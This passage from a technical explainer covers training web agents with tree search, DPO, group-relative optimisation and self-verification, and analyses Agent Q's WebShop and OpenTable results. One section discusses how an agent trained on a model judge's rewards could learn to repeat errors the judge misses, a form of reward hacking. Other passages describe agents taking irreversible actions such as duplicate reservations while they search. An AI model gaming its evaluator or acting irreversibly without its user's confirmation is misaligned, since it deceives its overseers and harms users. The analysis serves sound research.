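If the attempt earns the full score of 1, B's average rises to (0.5 × 3 + 1) ÷ 4 = 0.625, and the search will choose B again. If it earns 0, B's average falls to 0.375 and the search returns to A. The same update applies to every earlier action on the path, so a failure at the payment page also slightly lowers the value of the click that opened the restaurant's page.

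Small details of the formula affect how much the search explores. *Language Agent Tree Search Unifies Reasoning Acting and Planning in Language Models* (2023) uses the standard version, which divides by the number of visits without adding 1. With the numbers above, this version would choose C, which scores 1.52 against 1.38 for B. Agent Q's formula would also choose C if c were 2.

The averages measure how well the agent did after taking an action, including any mistakes it made later, so an excellent first click gets a low average if the agent has so far always gone wrong on the next page. More visits reduce this problem because the search gradually shifts towards the better continuations.

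### Turning the tree into training examples

After the search, the tree contains many states where the agent tried more than one action. Agent Q turns these into preference pairs, each with two actions from the same state, one marked as better. Failed branches are useful because they supply the worse action in many pairs.

A search on a live website can try most actions only a few times, so their average results are noisy. Suppose two actions each lead to success half the time, and the search tries each one four times. Their averages will differ by at least 0.5 in 29% of cases, just by chance. With 16 tries each, they would differ by more than 0.4 in only 2% of cases, but the search would take four times as long.

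Agent Q makes up for some of this by blending the search's average with the critic's opinion:

value(s, a) = α × (average from the search) + (1 − α) × (value from the critic's ranking)

The weight α lies between 0 and 1. Consider a user who wants a table for four on Friday at seven, and a page that shows tonight's free tables. The agent has three candidate actions. For illustration, let α be 0.5 and let the critic's ranking count as 1, 0.5 and 0:

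| Action | Search average | Critic | Blended value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Open the calendar | 0.7 | 1.0 | 0.85 |
| Click tonight's seven o'clock table | 0.4 | 0.5 | 0.45 |
| Open the reviews | 0.3 | 0.0 | 0.15 |

Agent Q compares every pair of actions in a state and keeps the pairs whose values differ by more than a fixed threshold. With a threshold of 0.35, it would keep the two pairs that include the calendar but drop the third, whose values are only 0.3 apart.

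The critic needs no extra clicks, and it can rate actions that the search has barely tried. But it uses the same base model as the agent, so if the model is wrong about the calendar, it may propose the wrong click and then rank it first.

### Direct preference optimisation

Agent Q trains on these pairs with direct preference optimisation (DPO), a method from *Direct Preference Optimization* (Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues, 2023). DPO grew out of work on training chatbots with human preferences. Researchers had usually trained a separate model to predict which answers people would like, then used reinforcement learning to make the chatbot produce such answers. DPO trains the policy directly on the preferences in one step.

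Its starting point is a trade-off. The policy should earn a high reward r, but it shouldn't drift too far from a reference policy π_ref, which is normally the model before this round of training. The policy that strikes the best balance has a known form:

π*(a | s) = π_ref(a | s) × exp(r(s, a) ÷ β) ÷ Z(s)

Good actions become more likely than under the reference, and bad ones less likely. β controls how close the policy stays to the reference, so a small β permits large changes. Z(s) makes the probabilities add up to 1, but calculating it is impractical because it requires a sum over every text the model could produce.

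Rafailov and colleagues' trick is to solve this equation for the reward:

r(s, a) = β ln( π*(a | s) ÷ π_ref(a | s) ) + β ln Z(s)

They then assume that preferences follow the Bradley–Terry model, in which the chance of preferring one action to another depends only on the difference between their rewards. Both actions come from the same state, so Z(s) is the same for both and drops out of the subtraction. What remains is a loss that involves only probabilities the model can compute. For a better action a⁺ and a worse one a⁻,

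loss = −ln σ( β ln( π_θ(a⁺ | s) ÷ π_ref(a⁺ | s) ) − β ln( π_θ(a⁻ | s) ÷ π_ref(a⁻ | s) ) )

- π_θ is the policy in training.
- The first logarithm measures how much more likely the better action has become since training began, and the second does the same for the worse action.
- σ(x) = 1 ÷ (1 + e^(−x)) turns the difference into a probability between 0 and 1, which is the policy's implied chance that a⁺ is the better action.
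- The negative logarithm makes the loss small when that chance is high.

In the booking example, suppose the reference policy opens the calendar with probability 0.2 and clicks tonight's table with probability 0.4, and β is 0.5. Before training, both ratios are 1, so both logarithms are 0 and the loss is −ln σ(0) = 0.69. If training swaps the two probabilities, the calendar's ratio becomes 2 and the table's becomes 0.5, so their logarithms differ by 1.39. Multiplying by β gives 0.69, σ(0.69) is 0.67, and the loss falls to −ln 0.67, or about 0.41.

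Each pair also produces a smaller update as the model gets it right, because the size of the update is proportional to 1 − σ, which in this example has dropped from a half to a third. When Rafailov and colleagues tried a version without this weighting, the model could degenerate and produce poor text.

DPO can also compare whole attempts, in which case the loss sums the logarithms over every step of a successful attempt and subtracts the sum for a failed one. Putta and colleagues used this version as their "outcome-only" baseline. It needs no search, but it makes every step of the successful attempt more likely, including the useless ones.

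*RL on Incorrect Synthetic Data Scales the Efficiency of LLM Math Reasoning* (2024) reports that, on maths problems, pairing whole correct solutions with whole incorrect ones did no better than ordinary fine-tuning. Choosing pairs around the step where a solution went wrong worked as well as ordinary fine-tuning on eight times as many problems. For agents, *Agentic-DPO* (2026) reports a similar advantage from comparing actions in a single state. It attributes a rival method's unstable results to that method's use of whole attempts.

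### What the theorem promises

Putta and colleagues support their method with a theorem, adapted from one in the maths paper. Suppose that in each state, the labels favour a⁺ over a⁻ with probability σ(Q(s, a⁺) − Q(s, a⁻)), where Q is the value of each action. The policy that minimises the DPO loss is then

π*(a | s) ∝ π_ref(a | s) × exp(Q(s, a) ÷ β)

This is the earlier formula with Q in place of r, and the proof is much the same. r is a reward for one response, but Q also accounts for everything that happens later in the task, so the theorem connects a simple comparison of two clicks to the reinforcement-learning goal of finishing the booking. *From r to Q* (2024) gives related theory for single words, showing that we can read a language model's own probabilities as values of this kind.

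In the booking example, the blended values differ by 0.4, so the labels should favour the calendar about 60% of the time (σ(0.4) = 0.60). The optimal policy would multiply the odds of choosing the calendar over the table by e^(0.4 ÷ 0.5), or about 2.2, raising them from 1:2 to slightly better than even.

Agent Q instead always marks the higher-value action as better when the gap exceeds the threshold, so gaps of 0.4 and 0.9 produce the same label. With such labels, the loss has no minimum and keeps falling as the odds in favour of the preferred action grow. In the worked pair, training had already pushed the odds to 2 to 1 in favour of the calendar, well past the theorem's optimum, and the loss would have kept falling if the odds had grown further. *From RLHF to Direct Alignment* (2026) describes this as a known weakness of DPO, which tends to overfit when preferences are deterministic. In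 practice, stopping training early and training the same weights on many different pairs both limit the overfitting.

The theorem also takes the values as given, so if the search's averages or the critic's estimates are wrong, the policy will be optimal for the wrong values. "Optimal" here means the best trade-off between value and staying close to the reference policy. An action that the reference policy almost never takes will therefore remain rare unless its value is very high or β is very small. This is one reason to repeat the procedure, using the newly trained policy as the next round's reference.

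### WebShop

Putta and colleagues first tested their methods on 1,087 held-out WebShop tasks, using xLAM-v0.1-r, an open model designed for agents.

| Version | Success rate |
|---|---|
| Base model | 28.6% |
| Fine-tuned on its successful attempts | 31.3% |
| Outcome-only DPO | 37.5% or 40.6% |
| Base model with search | 48.4% |
| Agent Q's training, with search | 50.5% |
| Average human | 50.0% |

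The paper gives two figures for outcome-only DPO, 37.5% in the caption of its results chart and 40.6% in the text, a difference of about 34 tasks. Preference training added 6.2 points over fine-tuning on successes by the first figure and 9.3 by the second. The ranking is the same either way.

Search added 19.8 points without any training, by far the largest gain here. Agent Q's training added another 2.1 points, which could be chance on a test of this size. Without search, its step-by-step pairs improved on outcome-only DPO by 0.9 points. Putta and colleagues suggest that shopping attempts are short enough for the model to work out from the outcome alone which steps mattered. The half-point lead over average humans is also too small to mean anything, and expert shoppers did considerably better.

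Newer results are well above these scores. Du, Liu and colleagues report 82.6% on WebShop in *Depth Before Breadth* (2026) for a 7-billion-weight model trained with reinforcement learning. Such comparisons need care because published results, such as those collected in *From History to State* (2026), often come from a much smaller version of the shop with only 1,000 products.

### Live restaurant booking

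The second test used OpenTable's live website. The agent had to find a given restaurant, choose the date, time and party size, enter the user's details and complete the booking. The xLAM model completed no bookings, mostly because it failed to follow the instructions for using a live site. Putta and colleagues switched to Llama 3 70B, a larger open model.

| Version | Success rate |
|---|---|
| Llama 3 70B | 18.6% |
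| GPT-4o, without training | 62.6% |
| Llama fine-tuned on 600 successful attempts | 67.2% |
| Then outcome-only DPO | 71.8% |
| Then Agent Q's training, without the critic | 75.2% |
| Then Agent Q's full training | 81.7% |
| Fine-tuned model with search | 84.3% |
| Agent Q's full training, with search | 95.4% |

Each row that begins with "then" starts from the fine-tuned model, so these are alternatives and not successive stages.

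The simplest method in the table, fine-tuning on 600 successes, produced most of the jump that MultiOn's announcement emphasises, from 18.6% to 81.7% after a day of autonomous data collection. It added 48.6 of the 63.1 points, or 77%, and needed no tree, critic or preference pairs. The more elaborate training added the other 14.5 points.

Comparing the stages by points gained slightly understates the later ones, because they had fewer failures left to fix. Fine-tuning removed 60% of the base model's failures, Agent Q's training removed 44% of those that remained, and adding search removed 75% of the rest.

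Fine-tuning on successes added 48.6 points here and only 2.7 on WebShop, most likely because every booking follows much the same route through one website. The base model may have lacked little more than familiarity with that route, which 600 good examples could provide. Each WebShop request needs a different product, and knowing how the buttons work doesn't help much in choosing it. Another possible reason comes from the maths paper, which found that a model learns more easily from its own correct solutions than from a stronger model's, because its own are closer to what it would already write.

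The same paper also found a limit to fine-tuning on correct solutions, which can contain useless or mistaken steps that the model then learns. When the researchers deliberately added more such steps to correct solutions, training on them made the model worse than it was before. A booking agent that opens the wrong menu, backs out and then succeeds would present the same problem. Preference pairs can correct it, because the search compares opening that menu with the alternatives.

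Both the search and the critic seem to have contributed to the remaining 14.5 points. Outcome-only DPO raised the fine-tuned model's score by 4.6 points. Training on pairs from the search tree instead raised it by 8.0 points without the critic and 14.5 with it. The critic therefore seems to have added 6.5 points, even though it was no more capable than the agent. This may be because picking the best action from a short list is easier than thinking of it.

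The paper doesn't give the number of test bookings, so it's hard to know how far to trust these smaller differences. With 100 bookings, each rate would have a margin of error of about eight points either way, and the three training methods would be hard to tell apart. With 1,000, the margin would be under three points. *MCTS-EP* (2025), which also combines tree search with DPO, provides some support for the general approach. It reports an average WebShop reward of 0.81, compared with 0.68 without the DPO training.

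Search still helped after all this training. The fine-tuned model with search (84.3%) did slightly better than the fully trained model without it (81.7%). Unlike on WebShop, the training also improved the result with search by 11.1 points.

### Who decided that a booking had succeeded?

WebShop calculates its own scores, but OpenTable does not report whether an agent has done what its user wanted, so Putta and colleagues used GPT-4V, a version of GPT-4 that can read images, as the judge. They gave it a summary of the attempt and a screenshot of the final page, and it checked the date and time, the party size, the user's details, and whether the agent had clicked to complete the reservation. They had also tried a Llama model that reads only text, but human checks showed that vision made the verdicts considerably more accurate.

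These verdicts supplied the reward for training. The success rates in the table appear to come from the same judge, since the paper describes no other way of measuring success on OpenTable.

The figures in the table are somewhat reassuring about how lenient the judge could have been. It accepted 18.6% of the untrained agent's attempts, so even if every attempt it accepted had really failed, it would have been accepting only 18.6% of failures. If it was no more lenient with the trained agent, the reported 81.7% would correspond to a true success rate of at least 77.5%, and nearly all of the improvement would remain.

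But training could have made the judge's mistakes more common. Suppose GPT-4V tended to miss one kind of error, such as a booking at the wrong branch of a restaurant chain, which none of the four checks covers. Attempts with that error would have earned full rewards, and the agent would have learned to repeat them. The judge would also have accepted them in the final test, so the score would have risen while the true success rate stayed the same or fell. Having people check a sample of the final bookings would have shown whether this happened.

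The 95.4% success rate is also hard to interpret because a search needs a reward at the end of each attempt to update its values, and Putta and colleagues describe no separate reward for searches during the test. If the search used GPT-4V's verdicts, the agent could keep trying until GPT-4V judged an attempt successful. Assuming independent attempts, an agent that succeeds 81.7% of the time would reach 96.7% with one retry after each rejection. On WebShop, one retry would likewise lift the base model from 28.6% to 49.0%, about what search achieved. The results with search are therefore not directly comparable with those from a single attempt, or from an agent that can't check whether it has succeeded.

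### Actions that a search can't take back

Completing an attempt on a live booking site means making a reservation. A search that completes ten attempts to book one dinner could leave the user with ten reservations, unless something cancels the extra ones.

Putta and colleagues warn that an agent may make many mistakes while it searches, and that some are hard to reverse, particularly in emails, payments and official filings. They conclude that this limits the websites on which Agent Q can safely operate, and that it may need additional safety critics and people involved in its training.

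The difficulty of undoing actions is easy to overlook because many test environments don't have it. *Language Agent Tree Search* notes that in many language tasks, an agent can return to an earlier point by pasting the earlier text back into the prompt. This restores the model's input but doesn't reverse actions such as sending an email or booking a restaurant table.

*REAL*, by Garg, Caples and colleagues, several of whom had worked on Agent Q, provides a safer place to search. It contains working replicas of 11 popular websites, including a copy of OpenTable named OpenDining. Dates, prices and table availability are fixed, and visiting a special address resets the site. For tasks such as bookings, a program checks the result by comparing the site's stored data before and after the attempt, so no judge model is needed.

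The best model in the original tests, Claude 3.7 Sonnet with extended thinking, completed 41.1% of the 112 tasks, while people given three minutes per task completed 96.4%. Stanford AIMS Lab's *REAL*, a later compilation covering 233 tasks, lists Claude Sonnet 4.5 at 74.7%.

An agent can't learn everything about the live site from a replica with fixed data. On OpenTable, another customer may take the last table while the agent is filling in the form. A sensible arrangement would be to search and train freely on the replica, then limit any search on the live site to steps that are easy to reverse, such as opening pages and changing filters. The agent would ask the user to confirm before completing the reservation.

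## Choosing between search, repeated sampling and reinforcement learning

Tree search needs to undo actions, so it can't be used on many live websites. Repeated sampling is simpler because the agent just makes several complete attempts, and an evaluator picks the one to keep. Both methods use extra computation on every task. Reinforcement learning uses a lot of computation once, during training, but the trained agent can then make a single attempt at each task.

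### How accurate the evaluator has to be

Suppose an agent completes a task with probability p and makes two independent attempts. If one succeeds and the other fails, an evaluator picks the successful one with probability a. The chance of ending up with a success is

P(success) = p² + 2p(1 − p)a

If an agent succeeds half the time, repeated sampling with a 70% accurate evaluator raises its success rate to 60%, and a 90% accurate evaluator raises it to 70%. An evaluator that guesses at random leaves the rate at 50%, so repeated sampling lowers the success rate only if the evaluator is worse than chance.

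Tree search relies on its evaluator more heavily, because it uses the evaluator's scores to decide where to look next. If a search had to make five correct choices in a row and could never return to a dropped branch, it would succeed 59% of the time with a 90% accurate evaluator and 33% of the time with an 80% accurate one. Real searches can return to dropped branches, so these figures overstate the problem.

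Chen, White and colleagues (2024), in *When is Tree Search Useful for LLM Planning?*, compared repeated sampling with tree search on database queries and school maths problems, with CodeLlama-13B writing the answers. They controlled the evaluator's accuracy by giving it the correct answers and then inverting its scores a chosen share of the time. Repeated sampling improved steadily as the evaluator became more accurate. Tree search did worse than repeated sampling when the evaluator was 80% accurate or less, and did better only once accuracy reached about 90%.

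Real evaluators were less accurate than that. When GPT-3.5-Turbo had to choose between a correct and an incorrect query, it was right 67% of the time on Spider, a set of database questions, and 64% on Bird, a harder set. Using a simple program to reject queries that didn't run raised these figures to 85% and 86%. Also showing the model each query's results raised them to 90% and 89%.

Even then, tree search was only about as accurate as repeated sampling. It answered 66.0% of Spider questions and 22.7% of Bird questions correctly, compared with 67.0% and 22.3% for repeated sampling. It also took 263 seconds per Bird question instead of 18. Chen and colleagues examined 28 Spider questions that, with their best evaluator, only repeated sampling got right. In 17 of them, the evaluator had scored a wrong query above a correct one. In the other 11, the search had stopped before finding a correct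 query.

These models are old, and the 90% figure comes from writing short programs, so it isn't a general threshold for agents. But evaluators are still a weak point, since even the current judges Subramanian tested often rejected successful web attempts.

### Does search beat several separate attempts?

*EXACT* (Yu, Peng and colleagues, 2024) found a larger benefit from search on VisualWebArena, a set of 910 web tasks involving images. Its agent, built on GPT-4o, retrieves written reflections on its earlier mistakes as it searches. To evaluate a page, the model writes a case that the situation is promising, a case that it isn't, and then a verdict. The full system completed 33.7% of tasks. Without search, it completed 21.9% but used about a ninth as many tokens.

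GPT-4o could have made about nine separate attempts at each task with the tokens that Yu and colleagues' search used. They compared the search only with single attempts and other kinds of search, so their results don't show whether it was a better use of those tokens than repeated sampling.

Extra attempts bring diminishing returns, because an agent tends to repeat its mistakes. *Agent Reinforcement Learning via Pivotal-Aware Self-Feedback Retry* (Guo, Shi and colleagues, 2026) measured how often agents succeed at least once in one, two or three attempts. A trained agent with 4 billion weights completed 67.9% of WebShop tasks with one attempt, 80.5% with two and 82.6% with three. If its attempts had been independent, it would have reached 89.7% with two and 96.7% with three. These figures count a task as completed if any attempt succeeds, so they assume that something reliably recognises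 a success. A search may do better on the remaining tasks, because it deliberately tries different actions where separate attempts would repeat the same choice.

Going back can be slow even when it is possible. If a website can't save its state, the agent has to reset the site and replay the first seven steps to try another action at step 8. Yu and colleagues ran copies of all the websites they used on their own machines, so irreversible actions did no harm.

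On a live site, repeated sampling carries the same risk as search. One compromise is to stop each booking attempt at the confirmation page, so the evaluator can compare the attempts before the agent confirms one. This is safe only if every earlier step is reversible.

### Training a model on whole searches

Yu and colleagues also tried to train the benefit of search into the model itself. They ran their search on 234 tasks from a classified-ads site and fine-tuned GPT-4o on the results in two ways. Imitation learning used only the actions the search finally chose. Exploratory learning used the whole search, including its estimates of how promising each page was, the actions it abandoned and its steps back. Whole searches make long training examples, so the researchers dropped those with more than 20 actions, which left 35 of 65.

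| GPT-4o agent | All 234 tasks | Tasks not used in training | Relative token use |
|---|---|---|---|
| Untrained, no search | 22.2% | – | 2.4 |
| Untrained, with search | 32.1% | – | 9.6 |
| Trained on final actions | 31.2% | 12.4% | 2.5 |
| Trained on whole searches | 27.8% | 18.6% | 3.6 |

After training on whole searches, the model could backtrack without a search program. In one example, the top result of its query for a coffee maker with a touch screen was a sofa, so it went back and used the category filters instead.

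Yu and colleagues emphasise that this model reached 87% of the search's performance, but that figure includes the 35 tasks it had trained on, of which it solved 80%. The two models' scores on tasks not used in their training are also hard to compare. The percentages work out to 37 successes out of 199 tasks for the model trained on whole searches and 21 out of 169 for the other. The searches for the 30 extra tasks were promising enough to select but too long to train on, so these tasks may have been easier than the rest. If the first model solved 16 of them, the two models would have solved equally many of the 169 tasks that neither had trained on.

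A result from Yu and colleagues gives some further support for training on whole searches. They report that, on those 169 tasks, the model trained this way gained more from being allowed extra actions than the other model did.

### Group-relative training

Agent Q trains on pairs of actions that a search has already collected. Online reinforcement learning instead has the current model make new attempts, updates the model on the results, and repeats the process. A common version for language models is group-relative policy optimisation (GRPO). The model makes several attempts at the same task, and each attempt i gets an advantage that depends on how its reward Rᵢ compares with the others:

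Aᵢ = (Rᵢ − group mean) ÷ group standard deviation

Training makes attempts with a positive advantage more likely and those with a negative advantage less likely.

If four attempts earn rewards of 1, 0, 0 and 0, their mean is 0.25 and their standard deviation is 0.433. The successful attempt has an advantage of (1 − 0.25) ÷ 0.433 = 1.73, and each failure has an advantage of (0 − 0.25) ÷ 0.433 = −0.58. If all four attempts fail or all four succeed, every reward equals the mean, so every advantage is zero and the model learns nothing from the task.

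A group of attempts is useful for training only if it contains both a success and a failure, as when writing guidelines. With eight attempts, the chance of this is 8% for a task the agent completes 1% of the time, 34% for one it completes 5% of the time, and 99% for one it completes 50% of the time. An agent therefore needs to succeed sometimes before training starts. The xLAM model completed no restaurant bookings, so it would have learned nothing from a reward for success alone.

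Reinforcement learning can still work when an agent rarely succeeds at first. *Learning from Environmental Feedback* (Huo, Xing and colleagues, 2026) collects results for Qwen2.5 models from earlier papers. The version with 1.5 billion weights completed 5.2% of WebShop tasks before training and 71.4% after group-relative training. Even a weak agent gets mixed results on a few of the easier tasks, and what it learns from those may help with the rest.

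A model that can't write its commands in the required format needs other training before reinforcement learning. In *Cyclical Entropy Eruption*, Li, Im and Li (2026) found that Llama 3.2 models couldn't produce valid attempts, so they first trained the models on examples of agent behaviour.

Search can also supply better attempts to learn from. *Empowering RepoQA-Agent based on Reinforcement Learning Driven by Monte-carlo Tree Search* (Li, Liu and colleagues, 2025) uses tree search to generate the groups of attempts used to train an agent that answers questions about software projects. The paper reports a 33% gain in training efficiency over ordinary reinforcement learning for agents. The reward comes partly from a model judge, so the method still depends on an accurate evaluator.

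Guo and colleagues' settings give a rough idea of how much computation training takes. On WebShop, they make 150 updates, each using 8 tasks with 8 attempts per task, for a total of about 9,600 attempts before any retries. A search that uses as much computation as ten ordinary attempts adds the equivalent of nine attempts per task, so it would reach that total after about 1,070 tasks. This estimate leaves out the computation needed to update the weights, but it still suggests using search for occasional difficult tasks and training for work that recurs thousands of times.

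### Giving credit to the right steps

Plain group-relative training gives every action in an attempt the same advantage, so a useless click in the successful attempt above gets the same advantage of 1.73 as the click that solved the task.

A refinement named GiGPO, short for "group-in-group policy optimisation", adds a second comparison. It looks for states that occur in several attempts at the same task, such as the same product page, and compares the results that followed different actions there:

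advantage of a step = advantage of the attempt + ω × advantage among actions from the same state

The weight of the second comparison is set by ω. This comparison provides some of the information that a tree search would, without having to undo actions, but only where attempts happen to pass through the same state. In the results that Huo and colleagues collect for the small Qwen model, GiGPO raised success from 77.9% to 90.9% on ALFWorld, but only from 71.4% to 73.8% on WebShop.

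**Feedback on three timescales.** Huo and colleagues, whose paper appeared in August 2026, add information from the environment's own responses. Their method uses three signals:

- The long-term signal is the final reward, which counts for less at steps further from the end.
- The short-term signal is +1 if the response shows that an action worked ("You pick up…"), −1 if it shows that the action failed ("Nothing happens"), and 0 otherwise.
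- The medium-term signal is −1 if all of the last few actions failed. If none of them clearly worked, it is a smaller penalty, and otherwise it is 0.

The method multiplies a step's long-term reward by a weight:

weight = 1 + λ × (α × short-term signal + β × medium-term signal)

Upper and lower limits keep the weight from becoming extreme. With λ = 0.4, α = 1.5 and β = 0.8, an action that worked has a weight of 1.6, an isolated failed command has 0.4, and a failed command at the end of a run of failures has 0.08. In a successful attempt, the model learns much more from the steps that worked than from failed commands. But if a failed attempt earns a reward of zero, the weighted reward for every step is also zero, so the weights can't credit the useful steps in that attempt.

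With the 1.5-billion-weight model, the method reached 95.3% on ALFWorld, compared with 92.0% for HGPO, the method it builds on. It scored 91.0% without the medium-term signal and 91.4% without the short-term one, so neither signal alone improved on HGPO. On WebShop it completed 75.9% of tasks, compared with 78.7% for the rival method GraphGPO. Shopping is a harder case for signals of this kind because the shop accepts clicks on the wrong colour as well as the right one.

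**Retrying from the mistake.** Guo and colleagues' method, from July 2026, has the agent read its failed attempt, write a short reflection and name the earliest wrong step. The environment then returns to that point, and the agent tries again with the reflection in its prompt. If a ten-step attempt fails because of a mistake at step 6 and the retry succeeds, steps 1 to 5 get part of the credit for the success, and steps 6 to 10 of the failed attempt get none. The reflection also earns a reward when the retry works, which trains the model to diagnose its mistakes.

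The benefit varied between environments. In Minesweeper, the agent won 78.1% of games within three attempts, compared with 48.4% for GiGPO. It won 61.5% with retries from the beginning instead, and 54.6% without the rule that withholds credit from the mistaken steps. On WebShop, it succeeded on 66.7% of first attempts, slightly below GiGPO's 67.9%.

Even people often disagree about which step went wrong. This method tests each diagnosis by acting on it, but it needs an environment that can return to the middle of a task. It is unclear how much interaction the method saves, because the paper reports about 44% relative to full retries in one place and 13.5% in another.

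**Judging progress afterwards.** An agent could also estimate its progress at each step. *Retrospective Progress-Aware Self-Refinement for LLM Agent Training* (Ma, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) first tested this on WebShop without any training. Estimating progress before every action reduced the success rate from 57.4% to 53.5% for a DeepSeek model and from 42.8% to 36.3% for GPT-5.1.

The researchers then had each model review completed attempts with known outcomes and estimate the progress at each step. With some of these annotated attempts as examples, the models succeeded on 59.6% and 47.3% of tasks. When the researchers replaced the estimates in the examples with random numbers and invented reasons, the success rates were 57.8% and 45.3%, so the estimates seem to have added about two points.

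An agent's estimate of its progress during an attempt can be misleading. In one case, an agent treated an available colour as already selected and estimated its progress at 80%. In the same situation, an agent with the annotated examples estimated 45% and correctly identified choosing the colour as a remaining step.

RePro, the training method that Ma and colleagues built on this result, has the agent estimate its progress during each attempt and again afterwards. A step earns a reward in proportion to the change in the later estimates:

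progress reward = β × (progress after the step − progress before it)

These rewards add up to the last estimate minus the first, because the intermediate estimates cancel out. The intermediate estimates therefore affect which steps get the credit, but not the total reward. RePro also rewards the agent when its estimates during the attempt agree with the later ones.

For models of three sizes, RePro's best WebShop success rates were 81.6%, 83.6% and 84.4%, compared with 75.0%, 78.9% and 79.7% after the same initial training without the progress method. With 256 test tasks, any one of these gains could be due to chance, but the rate was higher at all three sizes. The initial training used progress estimates from DeepSeek-V4, so the agents did not learn to estimate progress entirely by themselves.

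Ma and colleagues also found that RePro's later estimates distinguish successful attempts from failed ones much better than an ordinary agent's do. This is weaker evidence than it seems, because the model already has the outcome when it makes the later estimates.

### How training becomes unstable

Reinforcement learning can also make an agent worse. Li, Im and Li, in their May 2026 study, tracked entropy, a measure of how widely a model spreads its probability over different outputs. When a model trains on single-answer reasoning problems, entropy usually falls and stays low. In agents, it rose and fell repeatedly:

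1. Entropy falls as the agent learns the correct format for its commands.
2. Entropy rises sharply, and the agent begins to repeat sentences and choose product options that aren't on the page.
3. Entropy falls again as the agent concentrates on attempts that succeed, until the next rise.

The researchers trace the sharp rises to the similarity between good and bad attempts. Two shopping attempts may share nearly every step and differ only in the colour chosen. When training makes the failed attempt less likely, it also makes the successful one less likely. For small updates, the average change in the log-probability of a group's attempts is proportional to

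A₁c₁ + A₂c₂ + … + Aₙcₙ

Here cⱼ measures how much reinforcing attempt j also reinforces the group as a whole. In the earlier group of one success and three failures, if c is 0.5 for the success and 1 for each failure, the sum is 1.73 × 0.5 − 3 × 0.58 × 1, or about −0.87. The four attempts become less likely on average, and the probability moves to outputs outside the group, which may be worse.

Reinforcement learning can do lasting damage because if an agent repeats itself or invents details but still buys the right product, the reward reinforces those habits along with the success. In one run, a Llama model with 1 billion weights ended with a 0% success rate on WebShop. When Li, Im and Li added a small classifier that trains the model to represent successful and failed attempts differently, the same model reached 79.7%. The gains were smaller when training had not collapsed. For example,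 Qwen2.5-7B's success rate on WebShop rose from 77.0% to 80.1%.

One precaution is to track entropy, repeated sentences and invalid actions throughout training, and to save copies of the model regularly. An agent can pick up bad habits while it still completes its tasks, so the success rate alone may not reveal the early stages of the problem.

### Do agents learn the task or the interface?

A trained agent may have learned how to shop, or only which commands to type on one website. In *What Do Agents Learn from Trajectory-SFT*, Gu, Li and colleagues (2026) distinguished between these possibilities by renaming the available actions. The tasks stayed the same, and the agents still received a full description of each action.

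AgentLM-14B, which was trained on recorded attempts, scored 61.2 on WebShop with the original action names, 4.4 when synonyms replaced them, and 3.1 when meaningless symbols did. GPT-3.5, without this training, scored 46.0 with the original names and slightly higher with both kinds of replacement. In one failure, a trained agent kept trying to "click" even though the environment listed "find" and "press" as the only valid actions.

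Other trained agents lost much less. Training raised Qwen3-8B's WebShop score from 10.8 to 86.4, and the trained version still scored at least 80 with the new names. On ALFWorld, training raised its success rate only from 46% to 51% with the original names. With the new names, the trained version fell to about 37%, while the untrained version scored 47% and 52%. Testing with only the original names would have suggested that training helped slightly.

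Untrained models can also fail this test. GPT-5-mini's WebShop score fell from 36.2 to 1.3 when symbols replaced the action names, so not every drop comes from memorising an interface. The trained agents learned from other models' attempts through supervised fine-tuning, so the experiment doesn't show whether an agent that trains on its own attempts would develop the same weakness. It might, since it too sees only one set of names. Gu and colleagues suggest breaking complicated attempts into simpler examples that each focus on one tool. Testing saved copies of the model with renamed actions would also help a developer choose one that relies less on particular names.

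Even held-out tasks can be very similar to the training tasks. In *Retrieval-Augmented LLM Agents*, Ferraz, Deffayet and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned Qwen2.5-7B on a scripted expert's successful attempts and reached 94.1% on ALFWorld's standard held-out tasks. These tasks belong to the same six types as the training tasks, and in this study fine-tuning often failed to carry over to new types. Agents did substantially better on new types when their prompts included past attempts during both training and use. These results also suggest trying ordinary fine-tuning before reinforcement learning when good demonstrations exist.

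### Matching the method to the conditions

Reward quality should be considered first, because an evaluator that picks a bad attempt in search or repeated sampling harms only one task, while the same error in a training reward may lead the agent to repeat the mistake on every later task. When no reliable reward exists, some methods train on a vote among the model's own answers, but this can reinforce an error that most of the answers share.

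The table assumes that the agent sometimes succeeds. If it never does, it needs demonstrations, easier tasks or rewards for partial progress before group-relative training can help. A "long" task here has so many steps that it is hard to tell which ones decided the outcome.

| Environment | Task | Reward | Reasonable starting point |
|---|---|---|---|
| Resettable | Short | Reliable | Repeated sampling for occasional tasks; group-relative training for thousands of similar ones |
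| Resettable | Long | Reliable | Group-relative training with credit for individual steps; tree search for rare, difficult tasks |
| Resettable | Short | Weak | Two or three attempts, with program checks before a judge model chooses between them |
| Resettable | Long | Weak | A better evaluator first, since both search and training would amplify its errors |
| Live | Short | Reliable | Several attempts that stop before any irreversible step, then one final action |
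| Live | Long | Reliable | Training in a replica, then one attempt on the live site, with the user confirming irreversible steps |
| Live | Short or long | Weak | One attempt with human confirmation, and human labels on a sample of results before any training |

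## Running the loop without outside feedback

A reliable reward is often the hardest part of training to obtain. One alternative is to let a model grade its own work and train on the grades. This loop needs tasks, but no correct answers, test programs or human labels. Most experiments use maths and programming problems instead of web tasks, because researchers can then check whether the model's grades are right.

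### Producing answers and recognising them

Song, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Mind the Gap*, measure what a model can gain from its own checks. The model writes many answers to each question, grades them and keeps the ones with high grades. The generation-verification gap is then

gap = accuracy of the answers it keeps − accuracy of all its answers

Suppose a model answers correctly with probability p. It accepts a share a of its correct answers and a share b of its wrong ones. The accuracy of the answers it keeps is

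pa ÷ (pa + (1 − p)b)

The answers a model accepts are right more often than its answers overall only if it accepts a larger share of its correct answers than of its wrong ones. Suppose a model is right 40% of the time and accepts 80% of its correct answers and 50% of its wrong ones. The answers it keeps are then right 52% of the time. If it accepted 80% of both, the answers it kept would still be right 40% of the time, and training on them would teach it nothing about correctness.

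The answers a model accepts must therefore be right more often than its answers overall. This is possible even if the model grades less accurately than it solves. For example, a model that solves 90% of problems and accepts 80% of its right answers (a) and 20% of its wrong ones (b) would end up with a set of accepted answers that is 97% correct. The danger is a blind spot, where the model is as likely to accept a mistake as the right answer.

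Song and colleagues name two further conditions. The model's answers have to vary, or there is nothing to choose between. Training also has to reproduce the quality of the selected answers. If training loses ε in accuracy, the model improves by at least gap − ε.

The size of the gap depends heavily on the task. Qwen-2 72B answered 41% of a set of factual questions correctly, but its gap was below 0.3 points, presumably because a model that can't produce a fact can't recognise it either. The same model solved 8.8% of small sudoku puzzles and had a gap of 17 points. Smaller models in the same family, with up to 7 billion weights, had almost no gap on sudoku because they couldn't check a grid, even though that only requires looking for repeated numbers.

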